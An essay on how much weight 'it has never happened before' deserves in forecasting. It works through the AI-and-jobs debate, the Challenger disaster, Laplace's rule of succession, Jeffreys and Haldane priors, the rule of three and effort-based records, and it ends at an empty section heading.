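# How much weight "it has never happened before" deserves in technology forecasting

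## What the argument claims and what it assumes

An absence-of-precedent argument is an argument that an event is unlikely because nothing of its kind has ever happened. People make it about machines that have never failed and about economic upheavals that no country has gone through. Statisticians treat the problem as estimating a rate from a record with no events, and philosophers treat it as a case of induction, or inferring the unobserved from the observed. It comes up constantly in technology forecasting because many of the technologies people most want to forecast do not exist yet.

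One such argument, about AI and jobs, ran in The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%, and the magazine set seven centuries of economic history against warnings like his. Since 1300, by the economist Robert Gordon's reckoning, output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year, and slow growth at the frontier has meant slow destruction of jobs. Farming's share of the English workforce fell for centuries without a sudden collapse. Even the Industrial Revolution, the usual counterexample, took the number of Britons in work from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. People who expect AI to cause mass unemployment are therefore "predicting something that has never happened before". (The writers granted at once that it could still happen.)

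Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The event has not occurred in *n* trials, a trial being one occasion on which it could have happened.
2. If it had occurred, people would have noticed.
3. The next *m* trials will resemble the past *n* in whatever makes the event more or less likely.
4. So the event is unlikely in the next *m* trials.

The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a trial. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* gives the usual list of past scares: the printing press, the industrial revolution, the steam engine, electricity, the internet, cash machines and farm machinery. That makes seven trials, though the steam engine and the industrial revolution are arguably one. Counting years instead, from James Watt's engines in the 1760s, gives about 260. If each new technology had a one-in-ten chance of being followed by mass unemployment,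 there would still be a nearly even chance that none of the seven was (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Counted in years, the same history would almost rule out a rate of 2% a year.

Counting zero past cases also takes judgment. British wages barely rose between 1790 and 1840, a period economic historians call Engels' pause, and a pessimist could count it as a case of technology hurting workers. The Economist excluded it, arguing that war and grain tariffs had raised food prices and that machines were not to blame. That causal explanation may well be right, but historians had to argue for it, and the claim that there are no past cases depends on it.

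Most of the disagreement is about whether the new case resembles the past ones. David Hume asked in 1739 what grounds anyone has for inferring the unobserved from the observed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his answer as a dilemma that appears to leave no reasoning able to support the inference. A forecaster does not have to solve that problem, but does need some explanation of why the event kept failing to happen, because the number of past cases cannot show that they resemble the new one. For jobs there are at least two such explanations. The Economist's is that technologies spread slowly. The economist David Autor's, as IWB Blog's *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) summarises it, is that automating some tasks makes the remaining tasks more valuable and new occupations keep appearing, so that roughly 60% of American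 employment in 2018 was in occupations introduced since 1940.

Both accounts can stop being true. Autor's depends on there being tasks that machines cannot do, and as Quartz (2026) points out, we cannot learn from history what happens once a technology targets the capacities that kept human labour indispensable. This is also why two news reports from July 2026 do not contradict each other. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC News, 2026) reported that hundreds of economists had called for immediate action on AI's potential economic effects. McCrory was describing the record so far, while the economists were worried about whether the future will resemble it.

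Finally, the conclusion means little unless the forecaster specifies *m*. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

### Never this, never anything like it, never possible

"It has never happened before" can carry three different claims, and people slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim is that this exact event has never happened, which is true of almost anything described in enough detail. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were nearly six times larger than the next largest terrorist event on record, so their size had no precedent, though there had been many earlier terrorist attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used the sizes of recorded attacks to estimate the chance of at least one that large somewhere in the world over forty years. The estimate was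 11–35%, depending on the curve fitted to the largest events, and using only data from before the attacks gave a similar rate. So a forecaster in 2000 could have correctly said that nothing so large had ever happened and still worked out that the chance was far from negligible.

A stronger claim is that nothing *of its kind* has happened. Wars and pandemics are routine, as a columnist for the forecasting site Metaculus points out, because they recur often enough for people to know roughly how often. When the whole kind is missing from history, people draw incompatible conclusions. Some say the probability must be very low. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No such ship has ever killed humanity, but none has ever come, so there is no base rate, low or otherwise. AI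 as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that induction cannot supply the odds. If so, the record cannot supply reassuring odds either. A forecaster can also usually widen the "kind" until it includes some cases that did happen, so much of the work is choosing the reference class (the set of past cases to compare with).

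The strongest claim is that the event *cannot* happen. Establishing that takes a physical law or a proof, however many trials there have been. But a careless calculation can produce that claim by mistake. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives AI forecasting agents a standard formula for turning history into a forecast: if *k* events happened in *n* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*). The formula works well when *k* is three or thirty, but when *k* is 0 it gives exactly zero, however long the record is. A forecaster who takes that zero literally can never revise it, because under the rules of probability no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

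### The terms, with the Space Shuttle as the example

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster of January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the disaster. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that officials often accepted a risk because the shuttle had flown with it before without failure, which is an argument from absence of precedent. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

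A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened per trial. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, a base rate of about 1 in 25. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. For the shuttle after 24 safe flights, with flights as the unit, it was the chance that flight 25 would kill its crew. A prior is the probability someone holds before taking the evidence into account, such as an engineer's 1 in 100 before the first launch. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Twenty-four safe flights in a row have a probability of 0.79 if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight and 0.08 if it is 1 in 10, so the likelihood ratio is about ten in favour of the lower risk.

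Statisticians call each of those two probabilities a likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the rule in this form: prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. Someone who thought the two risk figures equally plausible before the first launch should therefore favour 1 in 100 by ten to one after 24 safe flights.

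The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, as the range safety officer Louis Ullian did when he counted the failures of earlier rockets. The inside view means forecasting from the details of this case, as NASA's managers did when they set that count aside because the shuttle carried people and its safety rested on "engineering judgment". Feynman noticed that they were inconsistent, since they also appealed to a history of mission success. The engineers' far better estimate came from people who knew the hardware, so the episode doesn't show that the inside view was the mistake. But detailed models tend to miss whatever nobody has thought of. The first full modern risk analysis of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. There have since been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins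 for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), which is four times the predicted rate.

### Thirty quiet years

Suppose that some event could have happened in any of the last thirty years and did not. How much should that lower anyone's estimate?

Three possible hazard rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% a year. If the rate is constant at *h*, the chance that the event doesn't happen in a given year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it doesn't happen in thirty years is (1 − *h*)^30. The last two columns of the table show how a forecaster who initially considers the three rates equally likely would update using Bayes' rule.

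| Hazard rate per year | Probability of 30 quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.74 | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 33.3% | 55.4% |

Thirty quiet years are about 17 times as likely under a rate of 1% a year as under a rate of 10%, which is strong enough evidence to nearly rule out 10%. But they are only 1.3 times as likely under 0.1% as under 1%, which is very weak evidence, because thirty years would probably pass quietly under either rate. Separating 1% from 0.1% as firmly as thirty years separate 10% from 1% would take about 316 quiet years, and few technologies have a record that long. The record also provides almost no evidence that the event is impossible, since thirty quiet years are only 1.03 times as likely under a rate of exactly zero as under 0.1%.

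So a record with no occurrences rules out high rates but barely helps distinguish between low ones. The boundary is very roughly one over the number of trials, here about 3% a year. Feynman described the same limit for the space shuttle. If its true risk of failure were 1 in 100,000, he observed, testing would produce only a string of perfect flights, and we could learn little from them except that the risk was probably less than one over the number of flights.

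Before looking at the record, the forecaster in the table would give the event a 25% chance of happening in the next decade. Afterwards, the figure is 6%. This large fall is justified, and anyone who dismisses a missing precedent as meaningless ignores it. But a 1% hazard rate implies a chance of nearly 10% over the decade and a 0.1% rate implies 1%, and the forecaster's 6% is an average that depends heavily on how plausible those two rates seemed at the start. Two people can agree on every fact about the thirty years and still differ nearly tenfold because they started with different priors.

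"Rules out" also needs some care, because a safe record can count against the true risk, as the shuttle's did. Its 24 safe flights were almost no help in deciding between the engineers and the managers, since they were only 1.3 times likelier at a risk of 1 in 100,000 than at 1 in 100. But they did count against a risk as high as 1 in 10, by that factor of ten. Decades later, NASA used everything it had learned from the whole programme to work out what the early risk had been. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reported the figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last; the published version has 1 in 12 for the very first. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet addressed what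 was driving it. At 1 in 10, a run of 24 safe flights has a probability of about 8%, so NASA had been lucky.

Anyone weighing an absence-of-precedent argument has to answer several questions in order. What probability does a record of *n* trials and no events support on its own (the rule of succession is the classic answer)? Would the event have shown up in that record, and do the conditions that prevented it still hold? Which past cases are comparable, how often have first occurrences happened in such cases, and how well have forecasters who bet against first occurrences done? How much should the specific evidence about this event change the resulting estimate?

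## Turning a record of zero into a probability

Suppose a forecaster knows only that an event could have happened in any of the last fifty years and did not. Standard statistical methods give it a chance of between 0.04% and 2% of happening next year. The estimates differ because the methods start from different priors about the event's yearly chance.

### The sunrise problem

The oldest version of the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume remarked in 1739 that anyone who called the sunrise only probable would look ridiculous. Richard Price thought it was only probable, and in a 1763 appendix to an essay by his late friend Thomas Bayes, he tried to work out how probable. He imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set and has no idea whether it will return. Price gave odds of 3 to 1 after one return, and 2 to the millionth power to 1 after a million.

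Price's figures give the probability that the sun's unknown chance of returning is better than even, not the probability of the next sunrise, as Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession*. A newcomer who has seen the sun return once can be 75% sure that its chance of returning is better than even, but the rule of succession, which came later, puts the probability of a second return at 2/3.

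That formula comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), he wrote that if something has happened on every one of *n* occasions, the chance that it happens next time is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). He dated the start of recorded history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, earlier, so he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. The naturalist Buffon had earlier put the chance that it would not rise at 1 over 2 to the power of the number of days, which is a decimal with about 550,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Laplace objected that Buffon had not known the right way to infer future events from past ones.

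People have ridiculed Laplace's bet ever since, usually without quoting his next sentence. It says that the number is incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons and sees that nothing can stop it at present. Price had likewise said that his deductions supposed "a previous total ignorance of nature". Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, called such probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise.

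The calculation was meant for someone who has a count and no idea what produces it. Very few forecasters are in that position. Knowing why the sun rises makes the next sunrise far more certain than the count does, but knowledge can also lower confidence. An astronomer who saw a stray star heading for the solar system would put the odds of another sunrise below 1,826,214 to 1, despite the unbroken record.

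### From a uniform prior to 1 in 52

For an event that has never happened, the repeated outcome is a year without it, and the forecaster wants to know the chance that the event will happen next year. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens in any one year. The derivation assumes that *p* is the same every year and that, for a given *p*, what happens in one year doesn't affect any other year.

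1. Before the record starts, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform prior.
2. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. Nobody knows *p*, so average that chance over all its possible values. The average is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*n* from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(*n*+1).
4. By the same step, the chance of *n*+1 quiet years in a row is 1/(*n*+2).
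5. The chance that the next year is quiet, given that the first *n* were, is the second figure divided by the first: (*n*+1)/(*n*+2).

That leaves 1/(*n*+2) for the event. After fifty years without the event, it is 1/52, or 1.9%. The rule of succession generalizes this to (*s*+1)/(*n*+2) for a record with *s* events in *n* trials. It amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

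The same answer can be derived without calculus by placing points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The first point marks *p*. Each later point stands for a year, and the event happens in that year if the point lands to the left of the first one. After fifty years without the event, the first point is the leftmost of 51. The event happens in the next year only if the new point lands to the left of all 51, and a random point has a 1 in 52 chance of being the leftmost of 52.

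To forecast over ten years, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each year passes without the event, updating after each one: 51/52 × 52/53 × … × 60/61. The product simplifies to 51/61, so the chance that the event happens within the decade is about 16%. This is less than ten times the first-year chance of 1.9%, because each further year without the event lowers the estimate for the next.

The weak point is step 1. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely is a definite and rather strange opinion, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It puts half of the prior on yearly chances above 50%. The event's chance in the first year, which Tom Davidson calls the first-trial probability when applying this kind of rule to AI, is exactly 1/2. Fifty years without a fusion-powered aircraft surprises nobody, but it would astonish a forecaster who really held the uniform prior,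 which gives such a record a chance of only 1/51.

Critics made this complaint in the nineteenth century, and the usual defence was that the rule applies only where there is no prior knowledge. Zabell answers that anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. John Maynard Keynes took the defence to its conclusion by asking whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true.

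### The Jeffreys prior and the rule of three

The most popular alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. Its density is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it puts more weight than the uniform prior near 0 and 1 and less in the middle. Statisticians like it because it does not depend on how they express the unknown chance. A uniform prior over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so two people who both claim ignorance and use uniform priors could disagree simply because one thinks in odds. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the Jeffreys version of the rule as (*s*+½)/(*n*+1). After fifty years without the event, the chance is 0.5/51, or about 1%, for the next year and about 9% for the next ten years, roughly half of Laplace's figures.

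Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are equally respectable ways to represent knowing nothing, so it should be worrying that their estimates differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much larger the gap between such priors can be. Both priors belong to the beta family, whose members work like an imaginary record that the forecaster adds to the real one. Beta(*a*, *b*) counts as *a* events in *a*+*b* trials, so after *n* trials without an event, the chance of an event in the next trial is *a*/(*a*+*b*+*n*). Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Jeffreys's is Beta(½, ½). Statisticians have also defended a third prior, Beta(0, 0), as neutral, but it adds nothing to the record and so gives a chance of zero.

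If the event had happened five times in the fifty years, these three priors would give 11.5%, 10.8% and 10%, and the choice between them would matter little. With no events they give 1.9%, 1.0% and 0%, because the numerator then consists entirely of the imaginary events and the real record contributes only to the denominator.

People who would rather not use a prior can use the "rule of three" to work out which probabilities the record excludes. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the yearly probability *p* at which *n* years without the event would have had a 1-in-20 chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. For fifty years, the limit is 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation). Statisticians call this an upper limit at 95% confidence, meaning that the method, if applied to many different records,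 would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

Doctors often use the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate much above 6%, but 6% would still be a high rate for a serious injury.

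Using an upper limit as an estimate can do harm. Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, so the chance that Casey had it depended heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. The test was experimental, and it had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were really zero, the diagnosis would be certain. With the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder falls to about 2%. A prior drawn from what specialists knew about the test gave a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of about 5%. Using the upper limit for false alarms therefore understated the danger to the child. A forecaster who plugs "at most 6% a year" into a longer calculation may likewise understate a danger while trying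 to be cautious.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects real knowledge, but their other example shows that this is harder than it sounds. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. A new agent replaces it, and none of the first 167 patients reacts. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, which is of little use to anyone choosing between the two. So they start instead by judging that the new agent's expected risk is the same as the old one's, 0.15%, and that there is a 95% chance its true risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgments, and after the 167 patients it gives an expected risk of 0.022%.

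The evidence for that sevenfold fall is very thin, since even at the old agent's risk there was a 78% chance that none of the 167 would react. The fall comes from the shape of the prior, which has about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million. Few doctors would describe their belief that way if asked, and it isn't obvious from the two judgments. A prior with the same average but less weight near zero, such as Beta(1, 666), would have lowered the estimate only to 0.12%. With no events in the record, the estimate depends most on how much belief the forecaster puts on very low rates, and people are bad at noticing how much they have put there.

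### Two seismologists and the length of a trial

So far the trials have been years, but they could be any length of time, and the choice changes the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists in a fictional region where instruments have recorded no earthquake for a decade. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial, so she puts the probability of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/(1+2) = 1/3. Byron, her assistant, treats it as ten trials of a year each. He calculates the probability of ten more quiet years as 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, so he puts the probability of an earthquake at 10/21, or 48%.

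Ada and Byron have the same instruments and data, but they applied a uniform prior to different quantities. Ada applied it to the chance of an earthquake in a decade, so before looking at the record she gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. Byron applied it to the chance of an earthquake in a year, which gave each year an even chance of an earthquake and a quiet decade a chance of only 1/11. Someone who applied it to the chance in a day would have started out almost certain of an earthquake within the decade.

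Sevilla and Erdil fix this by dividing time into shorter and shorter slices until their length stops affecting the result. Suppose the record covers *T* years without the event, the forecast covers the next *t* years, and each year consists of *k* slices.

1. The record is then *kT* quiet trials, and the forecast is about the next *kt*.
2. By the same cancelling product as before, the chance that all of the next *kt* are quiet is (*kT*+1)/(*kT*+*kt*+1).
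3. Divide the top and the bottom by *k*, and let *k* grow without limit. The two stray 1s shrink to nothing, leaving *T*/(*T*+*t*).
4. So the chance that the event happens for the first time within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T*+*t*).

Ada and Byron should both say 1/2. For the event absent for fifty years, the formula gives 1/51 (2.0%) for next year and 10/60 (17%) for the next ten years, close to what Laplace's rule gives with yearly trials. The choice of unit matters a great deal when people divide the past into a few large units, as they do when they say the world has been through seven technological revolutions without mass unemployment. It matters much less when the record contains many units.

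By this formula, an event that has not happened in *T* years has an even chance of happening within the next *T* years. The results are implausible when *T* is small. For example, a dam designed to last for centuries would have, after its first year, an even chance of collapsing in its second.

Sevilla and Erdil explain why this happens. They first tried a prior on the event's rate, λ events per year, that is the same whatever the unit of time. Only a density proportional to 1/λ has this property, and it works well for records that contain events. It fails for an empty record because it puts infinite weight near zero, and no length of time without an event removes that weight. The event then gets a probability of exactly zero for all future time, as it does when forecasters put zero events into the standard formula for recurring events. The repair counts one "virtual success", an event that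 nobody observed, so fifty years with no events give the same forecast as their basic formula gives for fifty years with one. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this artificially makes low rates unlikely, and that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route, using an argument about how long things last. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifetime. The thing will last at least another *Y* times its present age only if no more than 1/(1+*Y*) of its lifetime has passed, and the chance of that is 1/(1+*Y*). If the thing is the quiet period before the event, with present age *T*, and *Y* is *t*/*T*, then the chance of at least *t* more quiet years is *T*/(*T*+*t*).

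But the physicist Carlton Caves found a mistake in Gott's reasoning, which he explained in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott's rule is correct for someone who knows that a thing is under way but not how old it is. That person cannot use the rule to predict anything, because the prediction is a multiple of the unknown age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on the prior over total durations, after ruling out those shorter than the current age, as Caves wrote in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). For example, Gott's rule gives a fifty-year-old an even chance of reaching a hundred. The actual chance is much lower, because human lifetimes have a typical length, which can be found in a mortality table.

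Both formulas treat the length of the record as the only timescale in the problem, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If a forecaster knows of another timescale, such as how long comparable projects take or how quickly the obstacles are being overcome, it belongs in the prior. Dividing calendar time into shorter intervals resolves only the disagreement between counting in years and counting in decades. A forecaster who measures the record in research effort instead can still get a very different answer from the same history.

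### Giving "never" a chance

All the usable formulas so far implicitly assume that the event will certainly happen one day. In *t*/(*T*+*t*), the chance approaches 1 as *t* grows, and the same is true of Laplace's rule. Keynes mentions a German philosopher who used Laplace's rule to calculate that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the sun has at most a 2/3 chance of rising on every day of the next 4,000 years. Zabell redid the calculation and got 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of at least one morning without a sunrise.

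The cause is again the uniform prior. It spreads belief over a continuous range of values of *p*, so each single value, including *p* = 0, has a probability of zero. No record, however long, can then raise the probability of "this never happens" above zero. In Zabell's view, the uniform prior is not neutral, because adopting it means being certain that "never" is false.

De Morgan at one time accepted this consequence and denied that any finite experience could make a universal law probable. Most people find that hard to believe. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no exception. Under Laplace's rule, there is still about a 50% chance of an exception in the next stretch of the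 same length.

The solution is to give "never" some probability at the start. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea to three papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane turned it into a specific prior. He put half the probability on a rate *p* of exactly zero and spread the other half uniformly over all values of *p*, as in Laplace's calculation.

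1. If the event can never happen, *n* quiet trials have a probability of 1.
2. If it can happen, and *p* has a uniform prior, *n* quiet trials have a probability of 1/(*n*+1), as in the earlier derivation.
3. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never" is therefore *n*+1. The odds were even to start with, so the probability of "never" is now (*n*+1)/(*n*+2), and the probability that the event is possible is 1/(*n*+2).
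4. If it is possible, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*n*+2), by Laplace's rule.
5. Multiply the two: the chance of the event on the next trial is 1/(*n*+2)².

After fifty years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is 1/52², or 0.04%, by Haldane's method and 1/52, or 1.9%, by Laplace's. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1/52 × 10/61, or 0.3%, by Haldane's method and 16% by Laplace's. In Laplace's method, 1/52 is the chance that the event happens next year, while in Haldane's it is the chance that the event *ever* happens.

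Jeffreys proposed a similar scheme in 1933, dividing belief equally between "never", "always" and everything in between. He was thinking of populations, such as all ravens, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how he set aside part of the prior for the two extremes, none and all. For a long record with no events, his scheme gives the same result as Haldane's, because the first year without an event rules out "always" and both schemes give the other two possibilities equal starting weights.

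The prior probability of "never" doesn't have to be one half. If it is *q*, the chance of the event on the next trial, after *n* trials without the event, is (1 − *q*)/((*n*+2)(*qn*+1)). Haldane's published version has an error in the numerator, which Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected. The table gives the results for the fifty-year record.

| Belief in "never" before | Belief in "never" after 50 quiet years | Chance of the event next year | Chance within ten years |
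|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Laplace) | 0% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.3% | 11% |
| 10% | 85% | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 98% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.004% | 0.04% |

After fifty years without the event, a forecaster who began with a 10% suspicion that it was impossible ends up with less than a sixth of Laplace's figure. Many arguments about unprecedented technology follow roughly this pattern. One side assumes the technology will come eventually and asks when, while the other privately thinks there's a decent chance it never will, so each side takes the same fifty years as confirming a probability that the other finds absurd.

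Haldane's very low figure is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on comparing "never" with Laplace's uniform prior, which gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. Fifty quiet years are 51 times as probable if the event is impossible as they are under that prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues also work out what happens when the prior for a possible event leans towards low rates. If that prior gives the event a 1% chance in the first year instead of 50%, then by their formula fifty quiet years favour "never" by a factor of only 1.5, and belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. The chance of the event is then 0.27% for next year and 2.5% over ten years, about seven or eight times Haldane's figures. A forecaster with this prior is just as open as Haldane to the event being impossible, and differs only in starting with a more sensible idea of how often possible things happen.

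### What could settle it

Fit to the record is a poor way to choose between Laplace's prior and Haldane's. Fifty years without the event had a probability of 1/51 under Laplace's prior and 26/51 under Haldane's, so the record fits Haldane's 26 times better. But it fits certainty that the event will never happen better still, because that certainty gives the record a probability of 1. The same was true of every invention until someone made it. Choosing a prior by how well it fits a record of zeros therefore always leads to "never", which is wrong whenever the event is going to happen.

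Waiting longer would not help much either. As the thirty-year example showed, a record of zeros is almost as likely when an event is rare as when it is impossible. The economist Francis Edgeworth, reviewing a book by Keynes in 1922, said that a generalisation needs some initial probability from a source other than the instances examined. Forecasters have a few such sources.

A physical law can justify assigning a high probability to "never". Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, so nobody needs to count past failures to expect the next one to fail. As in Laplace's caveat about the sun, the forecast rests on an explanation of why the run holds rather than on its length. Confidence in "never" should then roughly match confidence both that the law is correct and that it applies to the case. People tend to misjudge whether it applies, because it is easy to mistake the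 limits of one design for a law of nature.

A proof can show that something must happen even if it has never happened in an enormous number of cases. Mathematicians use a formula called the logarithmic integral to estimate how many primes there are below a given number. The estimate was too high for every number anyone had checked. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved, without identifying an example, that it is too low for infinitely many numbers. In engineering, the nearest equivalent is a calculation or small-scale experiment which shows that the full-sized version would work.

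The simplest evidence that something is possible is an example of it in nature. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so before the first aeroplane nobody could reasonably have assigned a 50% probability to heavier-than-air flight being impossible. They could still have doubted that people would manage to build a machine that did it.

That doubt matters a great deal, because showing that something is possible rules out only a rate of exactly zero. Suppose Haldane accepted such a demonstration and moved the half of his belief that he had placed on zero to a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. His forecast for the next ten years would still be about 0.3%. To get near Laplace's 16%, a forecaster needs evidence that the rate is high enough to matter within the period. A bird is no evidence of that, because birds had been able to fly for thousands of years.

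## Checking what the record could have shown and whether conditions still hold

In formulas that estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, fifty years without the event count as fifty trials, even if nobody tried to make it happen in forty of them. The fifty-first year is also treated as if it will be like the others. Before using such a formula, a forecaster should check whether the record contains real trials, whether the event would have shown up in it, and then whether the conditions behind the record still hold.

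A record that fails one of these checks loses weight as evidence against the event, but that doesn't make the event more likely than it seemed before considering the record. A forecaster who has to discard all fifty years still has the prior, which may be very low for other reasons.

### Did anyone try?

A man who has never bought a lottery ticket learns nothing about the odds from thirty years without a win. He would not have won whatever the odds were, so those years have a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two estimates of the odds. The same is true of years in which nobody tried to build a given machine, and of years in which people tried but lacked an essential part.

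This can change a forecast a great deal. Thirty quiet years favoured a hazard rate of 1% a year over one of 10% by about 17 to 1. If people made serious attempts only in the last five of those years, the ratio is 1.6 to 1, and the forecaster has little reason to reject the higher rate. (The idle years do say something about how often people bother to try, which matters if they might lose interest again.)

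More often effort grows gradually, and then the forecast depends on whether we measure the record in years or in effort. Suppose people have worked on a problem for fifty years without solving it, and their effort has doubled every five years. Call the effort in the first five-year period one unit. The second period then has two units, the third has four, and the tenth has 512, for a total of 1,023. If the growth continues, the next five years will add 1,024 units, slightly more than the previous fifty years combined. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, *t*/(*T*+*t*), can be used with either effort or years.

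| What the forecaster counts | Past | Next five years | Chance of success in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Units of effort, still doubling | 1,023 | 1,024 | 50% |
| Units of effort, frozen at the latest level | 1,023 | 512 | 33% |
| Doublings of effort | 10 | 1 | 9% |

Every row has the same history. Half of all the work was done in the last five years and only 3% in the first twenty-five. "Nobody has managed it in fifty years" is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds, because people did little work on the problem for most of that time.

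The right unit depends on how work leads to success. Counting effort assumes that every hour of work has the same chance of succeeding, as when chemists test compounds at random. Counting doublings assumes steeply diminishing returns, so that each further chance of success takes twice as much work as the last. Here, counting doublings gives the same answer as counting years, because every doubling takes five years. Many real problems probably fall between these two cases, and for those a reasonable forecast is between 9% and 50%.

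The record also offers some evidence about whether to measure by effort or by calendar time. Someone who had counted effort all along would have given the problem at least an even chance of being solved in each new five-year period, and nine such periods in a row passed without success. After the first five years, that forecaster would have put the chance of forty-five more years without success at 1 in 1,023, while a forecaster using the calendar would have put it at 1 in 10. The failures therefore count heavily against anyone who expected early success, but much less against someone who thought from the start that the problem would take at least several hundred units of work, because that person expected no success before the last decade.

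A record fails this check if people will put about as much effort into the problem during the forecast period as they did in the entire past, or if nobody knows who was trying. This is why AI forecasters sometimes count researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years.

Choosing a better unit can also lengthen a record. The Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights, with three main engines each, amounted to 72 engine-flights. Feynman instead counted the engines' running time, including ground tests, which came to about 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions' worth for a single engine. In that time there were perhaps 16 serious engine failures, but no lost shuttles. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently fixing problems. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds,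 which works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

### Would the event have shown up?

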